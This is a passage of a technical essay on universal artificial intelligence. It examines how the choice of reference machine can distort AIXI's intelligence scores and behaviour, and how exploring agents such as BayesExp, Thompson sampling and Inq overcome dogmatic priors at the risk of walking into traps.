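ξ′ = (1 − ε)·μ + ε·ξ.

By the mixing lemma, ξ′ is a universal mixture. The score of any policy π on the new machine is

Υ(π, ξ′) = (1 − ε)·V(π, μ) + ε·Υ(π, ξ),

which differs from V(π, μ) by at most ε. One can therefore choose a single environment and find a machine on which intelligence means little more than success in that environment. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) states this consequence a year before Leike and Hutter's paper. It resembles an exam in which one question carries 99 per cent of the marks and the examiner may choose that question after meeting the candidate.

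This also shows that keeping the weights within a constant factor does little to limit how far a policy's score can move. If the old machine's programs need a 10-bit header on the new one, every environment keeps at least 1/1,024 of its old weight. Suppose the old weights sum to 1 and a policy scored 0.5. Its new score can be anywhere from about 0.0005 to about 0.9995, depending on whether the rest of the weight goes to hell, where every policy scores 0, or to heaven, where every policy scores 1.

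### Low scores for AIXI, high scores for doing nothing

In one of Leike and Hutter's three conclusions about AIXI and other policies, AIXI stays fixed and the measure changes. Let a be the first action that AIXI takes on some ordinary machine. Let ν be an environment that sends the agent to hell if its first action is a, and to heaven otherwise. Under the mixture (1 − ε)·ν + ε·ξ, AIXI scores at most ε, because it earns nothing in ν. Any policy with a different first action scores at least 1 − ε. For ε = 0.01, AIXI gets at most 0.01, while a policy that starts differently gets at least 0.99, even if it does nothing sensible afterwards.

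The proof relies only on AIXI's first action being fixed, so it works against every deterministic policy. It is less effective against randomised policies. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions by tossing a fair coin at every step. It agrees with the best policy for the first t actions with probability 2^(−t), and no reward is negative, so with γ = 0.9 it scores at least about 0.09 on every machine whose top score is close to 1.

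One can instead keep the measure fixed and build AIXI on a bad machine. Some computable policy scores close to the minimum under ξ, and a dogmatic prior makes AIXI copy it closely in every environment. The mixture ξ is one of these environments, so AIXI also scores close to the minimum under ξ. But the minimum may be high. If heaven has weight 0.6 in ξ, even this agent scores at least 0.6.

For every computable policy π and every ε > 0, there is a machine on which π scores within ε of the maximum. This holds even for policies that look stupid, such as doing nothing. To prove it, Leike and Hutter again use a dogmatic prior for π. AIXI with that prior has nearly the same value as π in every environment, including its own mixture ξ′. Since AIXI has the highest score under ξ′, π must score within ε of it.

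This statement alone is weaker than it sounds, because there is a much easier way to make it true. If heaven gets weight 1 − ε, every policy scores at least 1 − ε and is therefore within ε of the maximum. The dogmatic prior also lowers the scores of policies that deviate from the chosen one, which makes the chosen policy look intelligent by comparison. In the earlier example with ε = 0.05, if the weights are scaled up to sum to 1 and the chosen policy is "do nothing", inaction keeps its score of 0.3, while any policy that does something at the first step scores at most 0.048.

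### Moving the score and moving the rank

The choice of machine can thus change a policy's score, its position relative to other policies, or both. The following derivation uses the mixing lemma to set the two separately.

Let r be the target score, and let ρ be an environment that leads to heaven with probability r and to hell otherwise, whatever the agent does. Every policy has value r in ρ. With the mixture (1 − ε)·ρ + ε·ξ, the new score of each policy is

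(1 − ε)·r + ε · (old score),

which is within ε of r. The ranking is the same as before, because the same increasing function has transformed every score. If r = 0.7 and ε = 0.01, all scores lie between 0.693 and 0.703, and all differences between policies have shrunk to a hundredth of their old size.

The choice of machine can also change how a deterministic policy π ranks against other policies, by making the first action decisive. Only π's first action leads to the gamble between heaven and hell. If all other first actions lead to heaven, π ranks far below the best policy, and if they lead to hell, it ranks close to the top. The scores for r = 0.7 and ε = 0.01 are as follows.

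| Added environment | Score of π | Score of a policy with a different first action |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble after every first action | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0.693 to 0.703 |
| Gamble after π's first action, heaven after any other | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0.99 to 1 |
| Gamble after π's first action, hell after any other | 0.693 to 0.703 | 0 to 0.01 |

For every policy, every target from 0 to 1 and every tolerance ε > 0, there is a universal machine on which the policy's score is within ε of the target. One must choose the machine after the policy and the target. On a fixed machine, each policy has one score, which lies between that machine's minimum and maximum. No policy scores exactly 0 or 1 on any machine.

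The choice of machine can rank two policies in either order, as long as they act differently after some history that both can reach and later rewards still count. Each policy does better than the other in its own buddy environment, so a machine that puts nearly all its weight on that environment gives that policy the higher score. But if the two policies differ only after many steps, discounting keeps the gap between their scores small on every machine.

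### Symmetric machines

One response is to require more of the reference machine than universality. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, turned Υ into a practical test with rewards from −100 to 100. The first bit of each randomly chosen program determines whether its rewards are negated. Each environment is therefore as likely as the same environment with its rewards negated, and an agent that acts at random scores 0 because its rewards in the two cancel out on average. Leike and Hutter note that a symmetric prior would give random behaviour a score of 1/2 on their scale from 0 to 1.

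Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, develop this idea into a theorem. They let rewards range from −1 to 1 and allow only environments whose expected total reward stays within the same range. The dual of an environment flips the sign of every reward. The dual of a policy acts as the original would if it saw every reward with its sign flipped. Replacing both the policy and the environment with their duals leaves the agent's actions unchanged and flips the sign of its total reward.

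A universal machine can be modified so that every program must begin with the keyword POS or NEG. After POS, the machine runs the rest of the program as usual, and after NEG, it runs it with the sign of every reward reversed. An environment and its dual therefore have shortest programs of equal length and get equal weight. Summing over all pairs shows that a policy and its dual have opposite scores. A policy that ignores rewards is its own dual, so its score equals its own negative and must be 0.

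Alexander and Hutter also argue that this symmetry is desirable. They start from the weaker requirement that a policy with a nonzero score should not have the same score as its dual, since one seeks the rewards that the other avoids. Suppose an agent tosses a coin once and follows either the policy or its dual for good. This agent is its own dual, so by the weaker requirement it scores 0. If its score is also the average of the policy's score and the dual's, those two scores must sum to 0. In 2021 the averaging step was only an intuition about probability. Alexander and colleagues make it rigorous with their mixture construction and prove that the two forms of symmetry are equivalent.

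Symmetry blocks several of the tricks above. Heaven can no longer raise all scores, because its dual has the same weight and lowers them equally. Similarly, an environment that punishes a particular first action has a dual that rewards it. "Do nothing" scores 0 on every symmetric machine, so it can come within ε of the maximum only if every policy scores close to 0. This happens when nearly all the weight is on an environment that always gives reward 0, which is its own dual.

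Symmetry does not determine how policies that respond to rewards should rank. Suppose an environment gives a reward of 0.01 after the agent's first action. It then gives 0.9 if the agent repeats that action or −0.9 if it changes, and 0 on every later step. The dual starts with −0.01, then gives −0.9 for repeating and 0.9 for changing. If this pair gets nearly all the weight, split equally, a policy that repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a punishment scores about 0.9, while the opposite policy scores about −0.9.

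Another symmetric machine can favour the pair of environments in which repeating and changing are swapped. All the scores then change sign. AIXI built on either machine adopts the policy that scores well on that machine, and so scores close to the minimum on the other. Alexander and Hutter propose a further condition, that the machine give an environment the same weight however one relabels the actions, so that "always left" and "always right" score the same. This would not rule out the example, because the example depends only on whether the agent repeats its action.

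Alexander and Hutter construct a symmetric machine on which no program can determine, for every policy, whether its score is positive or negative. The machine gives nearly all the weight to an environment and its dual. The environment first gives a reward of 0.01 and waits for the agent to enter the code of some program T. If the agent does so, it loses 0.51 and later receives 1 if T ever halts. Consider a policy that enters T after a positive first reward and otherwise does nothing. It collects a total of 0.5 in the environment if T halts and −0.5 if it doesn't, while the dual contributes only −0.01. Its score is therefore positive if T halts and negative if it doesn't, and no program can decide which is the case for every T.

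They also consider using the absolute value of Υ, reasoning that someone who gets every answer wrong in a true–false test must know the right answers. They regard this as an equally valid measure of a different ability, that of pushing rewards consistently in one direction. In the example with repeating and changing, AIXI would score about 0.9 on both machines, but only because this measure gives full credit for collecting punishments.

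### Attempts to do without a reference machine

Samuel Alexander had earlier been more pessimistic about the measure. In *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), he objects that it depends on the choice of machine and is biased towards simple environments. Almost all environments have a Kolmogorov complexity above 100, but a policy's score depends almost entirely on the others. He therefore replaces the numerical scores with comparators, which determine only which of two agents is more intelligent. He concedes that Υ is easier to compute with.

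Bennett (2023), in *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, draws a broader conclusion from Leike and Hutter's results. Software does nothing until some interpreter runs it, so in his view a claim about the performance of software alone is always subjective. He compares the separation of software from hardware to Descartes's separation of mind from body. (He also writes that AIXI's Pareto optimality turned out to be a matter of interpretation, which is true only of the balanced kind.)

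Bennett's alternative describes a task by its inputs and correct outputs, both expressed in a finite vocabulary of statements about the world. A learner sees some correct examples and must find a policy that fits them. Bennett's learner chooses the "weakest" policy, the one compatible with the largest number of possible statements, rather than the one with the shortest description. He relies on earlier proofs that this choice has the best chance of generalising to further cases if all tasks are equally likely.

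Counting compatible statements removes the need for a universal machine, but it requires other choices. The count depends on the vocabulary, and the proof of optimality assumes that all tasks are equally likely, which is itself a way of weighting them. Bennett defends this assumption by arguing that any other distribution would imply that the environment favours some goals. He also optimises over the vocabulary, but admits that no finite system could use the largest one. His tasks leave out rewards, so he has defined a different kind of intelligence, and his proposal doesn't give a corrected value of Υ for AIXI or for "do nothing".

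Other work on universal mixtures still fixes a machine by convention. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) fixes one when defining its prior, then omits the machine from the notation.

### Choosing a machine for a purpose

Alexander and Hutter suggest that dependence on the machine could be useful, since there may be many kinds of intelligence. To measure intelligence at chess, for example, one could pick a machine on which chess-like environments have short programs. Legg and Veness make a similar point about programming languages. A machine modelled on Lisp would give more weight to environments that one can describe with lists, and one modelled on Prolog would do the same for logical rules. If the aim is to measure success in the real world, they think the best complex machine would closely resemble it, so that each problem gets roughly the weight it has in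 reality. Υ is therefore a family of tests, one for each machine, and anyone who reports a score must also name the machine.

For their test, Legg and Veness chose a very simple machine based on BF, a programming language with only eight symbols. They added an instruction for randomness, discarded programs that ran too long, and estimated each agent's score from its average reward in randomly chosen programs, 10,000 of them for most agents. In runs of 100,000 steps, the agents ranked in the expected order. Random behaviour scored 0, followed by a learner that only tracks the average reward of each action, then several versions of Q-learning, a standard method of reinforcement learning. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter runs it lost its lead because it learns slowly, but the order of the others stayed the same.

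Legg and Veness got much the same results when they changed the number of tape symbols from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or swapped the order of observations and rewards. They take this as some evidence that a simple and natural machine gives sensible results, but acknowledge that it is only one data point. All the variants were small changes to the same language, and none of the agents came from a hostile machine.

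They also expect AIXI to score highly on any machine, provided it can practise on sample environments before the test. Practice would defeat the crude trick with the first action, because AIXI would learn that its usual first action leads to hell. Practice might not help an AIXI with a dogmatic prior, because the prior would make it follow the chosen policy during practice too.

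## How contrived must a bad machine be?

Leike and Hutter describe the choices of machine that ruin AIXI as "unlucky or adversarial". Their constructions show that an adversary who can pick any universal machine can ruin AIXI. How unlucky a choice would have to be depends on how much a machine must differ from an ordinary one before AIXI misbehaves. That difference can be measured by the length of the compilers that let one universal machine run another's programs.

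### Compiler length in both directions

The compiler lengths between two machines can differ enormously depending on the direction. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an example that uses a string of a million coin tosses. The bad machine prints this string when its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, the machine skips that bit and runs the rest as an ordinary machine would. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the bad machine therefore takes a one-bit compiler, but running the bad machine's programs on the ordinary machine takes a compiler of about a million bits, because it has to contain the whole string.

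In his 2005 book, Hutter suggests accepting only machines that have a short compiler on some reference machine. Leike and Hutter consider requiring this in both directions, so that each machine has a short compiler on the other. The hope is that this limits how far anyone can favour complicated and unusual environments by giving them very short programs. They list upper bounds on both compiler lengths for their own constructions. In the table below, U is the ordinary machine, K(x) is the length of the shortest program for x on U, and "constant" means a number of bits that doesn't depend on m, π or ε.

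| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference, lifetime m | K(U) + K(m) + constant | m |
| Dogmatic, policy π, threshold ε | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + constant | −log₂ ε, rounded up |

The middle column gives the length of the bad machine's description. The description contains an interpreter for U, which takes K(U) bits, and the details specific to the bad machine. For the indifference machine, the only such detail is the number m, and 1,000 takes 16 bits in a standard code for whole numbers. For the dogmatic machine, it is mainly the policy. "Do nothing" takes a few bits, while a policy that plays chess well could take many. Limiting the description length therefore excludes dogmatic machines with complicated policies, but hardly affects indifference machines or dogmatic machines with simple policies.

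The right-hand column is the length of the header that makes the bad machine behave like U. For a lifetime of 1,000 steps, the indifference machine needs 1,000 bits. For ε = 0.01, −log₂ ε is about 6.6, so the dogmatic machine needs 7 bits. Leike and Hutter's proof gives the old mixture a weight of ε/2, which would require an eighth bit, but a slightly different machine needs only 7. Of the 128 seven-bit headers, one runs the program unchanged, and the other 127 add the rule that any departure from π leads to hell. Departing is then worth at most 1/128, or about 0.008.

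Compiler length can't rule out the Gödel prior. The prior's machine gives the same outputs as U on every program, so each machine can run the other's programs without any extra bits.

### What a limit on the header excludes

If we accept only machines that can run U's programs with at most 100 extra bits, we rule out the indifference machine for any lifetime above 100 steps, but we still allow the dogmatic machine with ε as small as 2^(−100), or about 10^(−30).

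These figures describe two particular machines, and a cleverer design might achieve indifference with a shorter header. The following argument shows that it can't be much shorter if the actions are to have no effect on the percepts, as on the XOR machine. Consider an environment that returns each action as the next observation, and suppose its program has k bits on U. On a machine that runs U's programs with a c-bit header, this environment has weight at least 2^(−c−k). So whichever m actions the agent takes, the percepts that repeat them have at least this probability. If actions have no effect on percepts, all 2ᵐ of these percept sequences must have at least this probability whatever the agent does. Probabilities sum to at most 1, so

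2ᵐ · 2^(−c−k) ≤ 1, and therefore c ≥ m − k.

If the echoing program takes 30 bits, indifference for 1,000 steps needs a header of at least 970. (Some machine might give all policies equal value while still letting actions affect percepts, and this argument doesn't cover that case.)

Dogma requires a much less contrived machine, even if the agent must obey for its whole lifetime without ever receiving a reward. For each step t, AIXI's class contains an environment that copies the mixture ξ until step t and gives reward 1 forever from then on. Before step t, this environment predicts exactly as well as ξ, so its weight in ξ stays at its initial value, which is at least 2^(−K(t)−d), where d doesn't depend on t. Every policy has value 1 in this environment from step t onwards. So at step t, whatever has happened, the expected value of "do nothing" under ξ is at least 2^(−K(t)−d).

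The same code for whole numbers needs at most 16 bits for any step up to 1,000 and at most 28 for any step up to a million. If d includes the length of the code's decoder, a header of 17 + d bits can make AIXI do nothing for 1,000 steps, and 12 more bits extend this to a million. Extending indifference from 1,000 steps to a million would take about 999,000 more bits. Since d may be a few hundred bits on a real machine, the gap is modest for short lifetimes but becomes very large as the lifetime grows.

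In an environment that gives regular rewards, a short header can keep AIXI on a worse action forever. A 13-bit header did so in the earlier example with rewards of 0.3 and 1. Requiring short compilers therefore rules out long-lived indifference far more readily than it rules out dogma about simple policies.

### Natural compared with what?

Leike and Hutter write that both machines "should be considered unnatural". For the indifference machine, they can point to its lack of short programs. The dogmatic machine does have short programs, since every program for U becomes only seven bits longer on it when ε = 0.01. It seems unnatural because it has a built-in rule about one particular policy.

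*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) discusses the same difficulty for prediction. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines, while one that prints ten zeros and then ones forever takes six. The first sequence is simpler on a "natural" machine, but the second is simpler on a "gruesome" one. Neth takes the name from Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Which sequence is simpler depends on the operations that a language treats as basic, and without a principled reason to prefer natural machines, the theory cannot justify predicting another zero after the first ten. Similarly, the dogmatic machine treats punishment for leaving π as basic.

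Compiler length doesn't supply the missing reason because, as Leike and Hutter admit, it "just pushes the choice of the UTM to the reference machine". If we take the dogmatic machine for "do nothing" as the reference and test the ordinary machine against it, the two compiler lengths swap places. If both are short, each machine passes the test when the other is the reference, so the test doesn't show which of them is natural.

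The difference between the two directions of emulation looks more promising. In Müller's example, the bad machine is hard to emulate and the good one is easy. Müller hoped to turn this into a natural probability distribution over machines by letting them emulate one another at random, but he proved that no stationary distribution exists for the set of all computers. Leike and Hutter's machines would be awkward cases for such a test anyway. Their indifference machine reverses the pattern in Müller's example, since it is easy to emulate on U but U is hard to emulate on it.

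Averaging over all universal machines doesn't avoid the choice either, because the average needs weights. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves for sequences without actions that such averages are exactly the universal mixtures one already gets from single machines. The proof carries over to environments. Take any universal mixture ξ, dogmatic or not, and any average A over all universal mixtures, with weights that a program can approximate from below. A belongs to AIXI's class, so it has some weight in ξ. Remove a small part δ of that weight and rescale what remains, which gives another universal mixture ξ″. Then

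ξ = (1 − δ)·ξ″ + δ·A.

The right-hand side is an average over all universal mixtures, with most of the weight on ξ″, so a dogmatic prior is also an average over all machines. Young calls his result a partial answer to the search for natural machines: if some subclass of machines is better for induction, it can't allow arbitrary weights.

Another option is to rely only on conclusions that hold for every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) defines its theory's predictions this way. This suits prediction, but it would give an agent almost no advice, because a dogmatic prior can make any first action the only optimal one. On-policy convergence would still hold for every machine, but it doesn't tell the agent what to do.

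### Is it news that a bad prior leads to bad decisions?

Any Bayesian agent with a bad prior makes bad decisions, so when the 2015 result appeared, one response was that it was nothing new. Leike and Hutter themselves note that Peter Sunehag and Hutter had anticipated drastic consequences from a bad choice of machine.

Universality excludes almost nothing when the prior belongs to an agent. Many people thought it ruled out bad priors, or at least made them harmless in the long run, and for prediction this is largely true. Neth describes the standard defence, which is that any two of Solomonoff's priors almost surely come to agree as data accumulate.

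*From AGI to ASI* (2026), which cites the 2024 textbook by Hutter, David Quarel and Elliot Catt, still describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" because algorithmic information theory motivates it. It explains AIXI's optimality by saying that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this prior. This is correct, but it is equally correct for an AIXI whose dogmatic prior makes it do nothing. The theory motivates giving simple environments more weight, but it doesn't determine which machine to use to measure simplicity.

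### Is it rational to avoid a probable hell?

Other readers argued that the agent is right to avoid an action that probably leads to hell, and AIXI is indeed acting optimally given its prior. If we drew worlds at random using the weights of the dogmatic machine with seven-bit headers, the first departure from π would lead to hell in at least 127 of every 128, on average.

The dispute is therefore about the prior. The designer set its odds by allocating headers, but the defenders can reply that an ordinary machine's odds also come from the lengths of its programs, not from evidence about the world. To call the agent irrational, we need a reason to think the ordinary machine's odds are better, and universality doesn't provide one.

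### Would an ordinary programming language be safe?

Several readers suspected in 2015 that only a machine designed to cause the problem would have it, and that a common programming language would avoid it. None offered a proof, and some said they were relying on intuition.

There is a good argument that a bad machine must be contrived. In most languages, a rule that punishes departures from π makes a program longer. If the rule adds 30 bits, the punishing copy of an environment has about a billionth of the weight of the original. So an ordinary language doesn't make every environment punish departures from one policy.

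This doesn't show that AIXI would explore sensibly. Whether it tries a new action depends on the total weight of the environments in which that action turns out badly, compared with those in which it turns out well, and short programs may favor one side. For AIXI, an environment that stops is as bad as hell, and in many languages "if the action is 1, stop" is probably shorter than "if the action is 1, give reward 1 forever". A difference of five bits, which is less than one character of ordinary text, gives odds of 32 to 1, the same odds that kept the agent in the earlier choice between heaven and hell from ever trying the other action.

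In a language that favours stopping, programs that stop at the first 0 are just as short as programs that stop at the first 1. But once the agent has taken action 0 and continued to receive percepts, it has ruled out the programs that stop at the first 0, while those that stop at the first 1 remain. Experience therefore makes familiar actions look safer than untried ones. Whether this stops AIXI from exploring depends on how much weight it gives to more ordinary environments, in which an untried action has moderate consequences similar to those of familiar actions.

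No language can protect AIXI from an opponent who chooses the environment after the language is fixed, because the opponent can choose one that sends AIXI to hell for whatever it does first. Orseau's "good enough" effect also occurs on every universal machine. With an ordinary language, we can hope at most that AIXI explores reasonably before it stops exploring, in environments that nobody chose to defeat it.

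Later work on AIXI mostly does not specify which universal machine to use. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces rewards with more general utility functions and defines AIXI through "a universal mixture", which allows a dogmatic mixture. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* calls weights based on Kolmogorov complexity a natural choice of prior, but these weights also depend on the machine.

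As of October 2026, nobody appears to have proved whether AIXI on an ordinary machine behaves dogmatically. Experiments could provide only partial evidence. One could list all short programs in a simple language and compare those that punish an untried action with those that reward it, but some programs that seem to have stalled may still produce a percept later. Longer programs also carry weight, and there are far too many to run. A proof of safety would need to bound the total weight of the punishing environments after every history the agent might face, and no program can calculate those weights exactly.

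## Can added exploration free the agent from its machine?

An agent that discounts the future has to start collecting reward early, so it relies on its prior before testing it. Leike and Hutter see this as the underlying cause of AIXI's problems, and they suggest adding exploration even when it doesn't increase expected reward. Several agents that explore this way eventually overcome any dogmatic prior, whichever universal machine they use. They do so by testing the threat of hell, which is a good idea only if the threat is false.

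### A standard that doesn't mention the prior

Let μ be the true environment and h the history the agent has produced so far. The agent's shortfall is

V*(μ | h) − V(π, μ | h),

where V* is the best value any policy could achieve from that point on. Asymptotic optimality requires this shortfall to vanish over time, and it comes in three common versions.

| Version | What must converge to 0 in every environment |
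|---|---|
| Strong | The shortfall, with probability 1 |
| Weak | The average shortfall over all steps so far, with probability 1 |
| In mean | The expected shortfall at step t |

Tor Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak versions in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011). All three versions, like Pareto optimality, are defined for each environment separately and need no weights, but they exclude many policies, which Pareto optimality does not. Orseau's theorem shows that AIXI's policy is among those excluded. An agent may still use a prior to choose its actions, but if its asymptotic optimality can be proved for every positive prior, the guarantee holds on every universal machine.

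The impossibility result for deterministic policies concerns strong asymptotic optimality. Suppose action β always gives a reward of 1/2 and action α gives 0. As in Orseau's proof, α might begin to give 1 after the policy stops trying it, so the policy has to keep trying α. With γ = 0.9, each try lowers the value by 0.05 as long as α gives 0, so the policy's value repeatedly falls at least 0.05 short of the optimum.

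An agent can make these tries and still satisfy the weak version, as long as they become rare. Randomising helps even more, because a policy that tries α with probability 1/t at step t will try it infinitely often, yet the expected loss from the next few tries shrinks to 0.

Occasional random actions aren't always enough. A reward may lie at the end of a long path, so the agent has to explore for a whole effective horizon at a time. Opportunities may also be too rare. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) mentions environments with features that appear only at exponentially spaced times. If an action pays off only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, an agent that explores with probability 1/t at step t has a 29 per cent chance of never exploring at any of those steps.

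*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* also proves that no computable agent is asymptotically optimal in this class. The agents below, like AIXI, are therefore ideals to approximate.

### BayesExp

Lattimore defined BayesExp in his 2013 thesis. It combines AIXI with an agent that seeks only knowledge. If the agent's weights change from w(ν | h) to w(ν | hh′) after it sees some further percepts h′, its information gain is

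Σ w(ν | hh′) · log [w(ν | hh′) / w(ν | h)].

This is large when the percepts change the agent's beliefs a lot. A screen of random noise may be full of surprises, but it doesn't help to tell environments apart, so it yields no information gain. BayesExp uses a threshold θₜ that falls towards 0 and repeats the following steps:

1. Find the policy with the highest expected information gain over the effective horizon.
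2. If that gain exceeds θₜ, follow this policy for the whole horizon.
3. Otherwise, take one action as AIXI would.

In the earlier bandit, arm A gives a reward of 0.1 and arm B gives 0.9. Suppose, for simplicity, that the agent considers only two possibilities, and that the dogmatic prior with ε = 0.05 gives weight 1/21 to B giving 0.9 and 20/21 to B leading to hell. AIXI pulls A forever. One pull of B would reveal which possibility is true, for an expected information gain of 0.28 bits. If BayesExp's exploration threshold is 1/√t bits, the threshold first drops below that gain at step 14, so BayesExp pulls B and learns that it gives 0.9.

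As long as the agent obeys, the probability it assigns to hell stays the same, so the information it could gain by disobeying doesn't shrink. The threshold keeps falling and must eventually drop below that amount.

This can take a long time. With ε = 2^(−30), a pull of B has an expected gain of only about 3 × 10^(−8) bits, and the threshold takes about 10¹⁵ steps to fall that far. At a million steps per second, the agent would pull A for 37 years.

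Exploration becomes rarer because the agent has a finite amount to learn. If the prior has an entropy (total uncertainty) of 100 bits, the agent can't expect to gain more than 100 bits over its lifetime. It therefore expects, by its own probabilities, at most 10,000 bursts of exploration before the threshold falls below 0.01. Requiring finite entropy doesn't exclude dogmatic priors, since giving every environment a punishing copy adds at most one bit of entropy.

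BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows more slowly than its age. Geometric discounting meets this condition. With discount weights of 1/t², however, the horizon at time t is about 99t steps, so a single burst of exploration takes up most of the agent's life so far and keeps its average performance below optimal.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which W. R. Thompson proposed for bandits in 1933, lets an agent explore without calculating what it might learn. The agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. It follows that environment's best policy for one effective horizon, then updates its weights and draws again.

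In *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) present the Thompson sampling agent as an answer to the results about bad priors. They prove that it is asymptotically optimal in mean for any countable class of environments that contains the true one, with any positive prior and any discounting.

In the bandit above, the agent has a 1/21 chance on each draw of picking the possibility that B pays. The weights stay the same until it does, so it takes 21 draws on average. With ε = 2^(−30), it takes about a billion draws. A designer can also delay the agent by putting nearly all the weight on the dogmatic mixture itself, which belongs to AIXI's class. The agent then draws that mixture nearly every time, and acts like the dogmatic AIXI whenever it does.

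The proof starts from on-policy convergence, a guarantee that AIXI also has. But a Thompson sampler's own policy includes, with some probability, the best policy of every environment that keeps a positive weight. Learning about its own policy therefore teaches it about those policies too. Let ρ be an environment the agent draws late in its life, and write π_μ and π_ρ for the best policies in μ and ρ. With high probability,

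V(π_μ, μ) ≈ V(π_μ, ρ) ≤ V(π_ρ, ρ) ≈ V(π_ρ, μ).

The two approximate equalities hold because μ and ρ now give nearly the same predictions under either policy. The inequality holds because π_ρ is the best policy in ρ. So following the drawn environment's policy is nearly as good as following the best policy for the true environment.

Thompson sampling is not strongly asymptotically optimal, because it commits itself for a whole horizon. Suppose staying put gives 1/2 per step, while a detour of at least two steps gives nothing but might, in some environments, end at a treasure. The agent will set out on this detour infinitely often. After the first step, turning back has a value of 0.45 with γ = 0.9, but the agent goes on, which is worth at most 0.405. The shortfall of 0.045 returns on every detour. (Cohen and colleagues call the agent weakly asymptotically optimal, but the 2016 theorem concerns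 the mean, and neither property implies the other.)

Leike and colleagues also bound the agent's regret, the total expected reward it loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. In general, regret can grow in proportion to time, because one wrong step may lead to hell. They therefore assume that the environment is recoverable. This means that the difference in value between switching to the best policy at step t and having followed it from the start goes to 0 as t grows, however badly the agent acted before the switch. Under this assumption and mild conditions on discounting, the average regret per step goes to 0.

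The conditions on discounting allow γ = 0.9, but the horizon then stays at 44 steps, and the environment must allow ever more complete recovery within that time. Discount weights of e^(−√t)/√t make recovery easier because the horizon grows to about 940 steps by step 10,000 and keeps growing.

Exploration can lose a lot of reward even without traps. Suppose one arm of a bandit always gives reward 0.99, and exactly one of 100 other arms gives 1 while the rest give nothing. If the agent considers the 100 possibilities equally likely, AIXI with γ = 0.9 chooses the 0.99 arm. A Thompson sampler tries about 50 arms that give nothing, on average, before it finds the best one. Even if it pulls each of them only once, it needs about 4,900 further steps to make up the lost reward.

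### Optimism and inquisitiveness

An optimistic agent acts as if the most favourable environment that still fits its experience were the true one. If the rewards are lower than that environment would give, the agent rules it out. A threat of hell doesn't deter such an agent as long as its remaining candidates include an environment without the threat. Peter Sunehag and Hutter proved asymptotic optimality for such agents, but Cohen and colleagues note that the result covers only restricted sets of environments.

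When Leike and Hutter reviewed these standards in 2015, they listed strong asymptotic optimality as impossible. That is true only of deterministic policies. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, describe a randomised agent, Inq, that achieves it in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Inq considers the most informative plans of every length m, including plans it could have begun up to m − 1 steps ago. At each step it follows any one of these plans with probability

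min{1/(m²(m + 1)), η · expected information gain},

where η is a constant, and otherwise acts as AIXI would.

Inq never commits to an exploratory plan, so to complete a three-step plan it has to pick that plan three times in a row, each time with probability at most 1/36. This avoids the drops in value that occur in the middle of a detour under Thompson sampling. As the expected information gain goes to 0, so do the probability of exploring and the resulting shortfall in value.

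### Testing threats that are real

All these agents escape a dogmatic prior because no threat deters them forever. But to the agent, a hell that gets its weight from a strange universal machine looks the same as one that exists. If pulling B really destroyed the agent, BayesExp with the threshold above would still pull it at step 14. Leike and Hutter acknowledge that BayesExp must take actions that it estimates are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

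An agent that ends up in hell can still be asymptotically optimal, because its shortfall there is 0. Cohen and colleagues write that an agent in a trap is "(finally) acting optimally".

They also prove that every strongly asymptotically optimal agent faces this danger. They assume that the true environment contains no heaven, so the agent can't bring its value arbitrarily close to 1 as time goes on. The environment may still give reward 1 infinitely often, because a value near 1 requires sustained reward. With γ = 0.9, for example, it requires nearly full reward for most of the next 44 steps. Under this assumption, when such an agent acts, each event either happens or becomes inaccessible with probability 1.

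An event stays accessible if some recognisable situation recurs forever and some computable policy, followed from that situation for a fixed number of steps, causes the event with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, in the paper's term, "incapacitated", meaning that it no longer has any such opportunity to destroy itself. The proof doesn't depend on a particular definition of destruction, which could be receiving reward 0 forever or reaching a state in which actions no longer affect percepts.

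The main step is to show that a strongly asymptotically optimal agent tries every computable plan infinitely often from any recurring situation. Suppose instead that it carries out some plan exactly n times and then never again. Consider an environment identical to the true one, except that carrying out the plan for the (n + 1)th time leads to heaven, where the reward is 1 forever. The agent sees the same percepts in both environments, so it never finds this heaven. Whenever the situation recurs in the modified environment, the best available value is 1, but the agent's own value stays below 1 by a margin that doesn't vanish, because the true environment has no heaven. The agent therefore isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, which contradicts the assumption.

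If a plan destroys the agent with probability at least 0.01 each time the agent tries it, the chance of surviving 500 tries is below 1 per cent, and the chance of surviving infinitely many is 0. The theorem is slightly weaker for weakly optimal agents because it requires the dangerous situation to recur in a positive fraction of all steps. Cohen and colleagues add that Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq all try everything even if there is a heaven.

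The theorem allows an agent to do useful work for a very long time before it is destroyed or incapacitated. But it makes AIXI's reluctance to explore look less like a defect, and Cohen and colleagues call that reluctance reasonable. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never jumped to find out, as an asymptotically optimal agent would have, so he could never rule out that he was missing something wonderful.

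### Leaving exploration to a mentor

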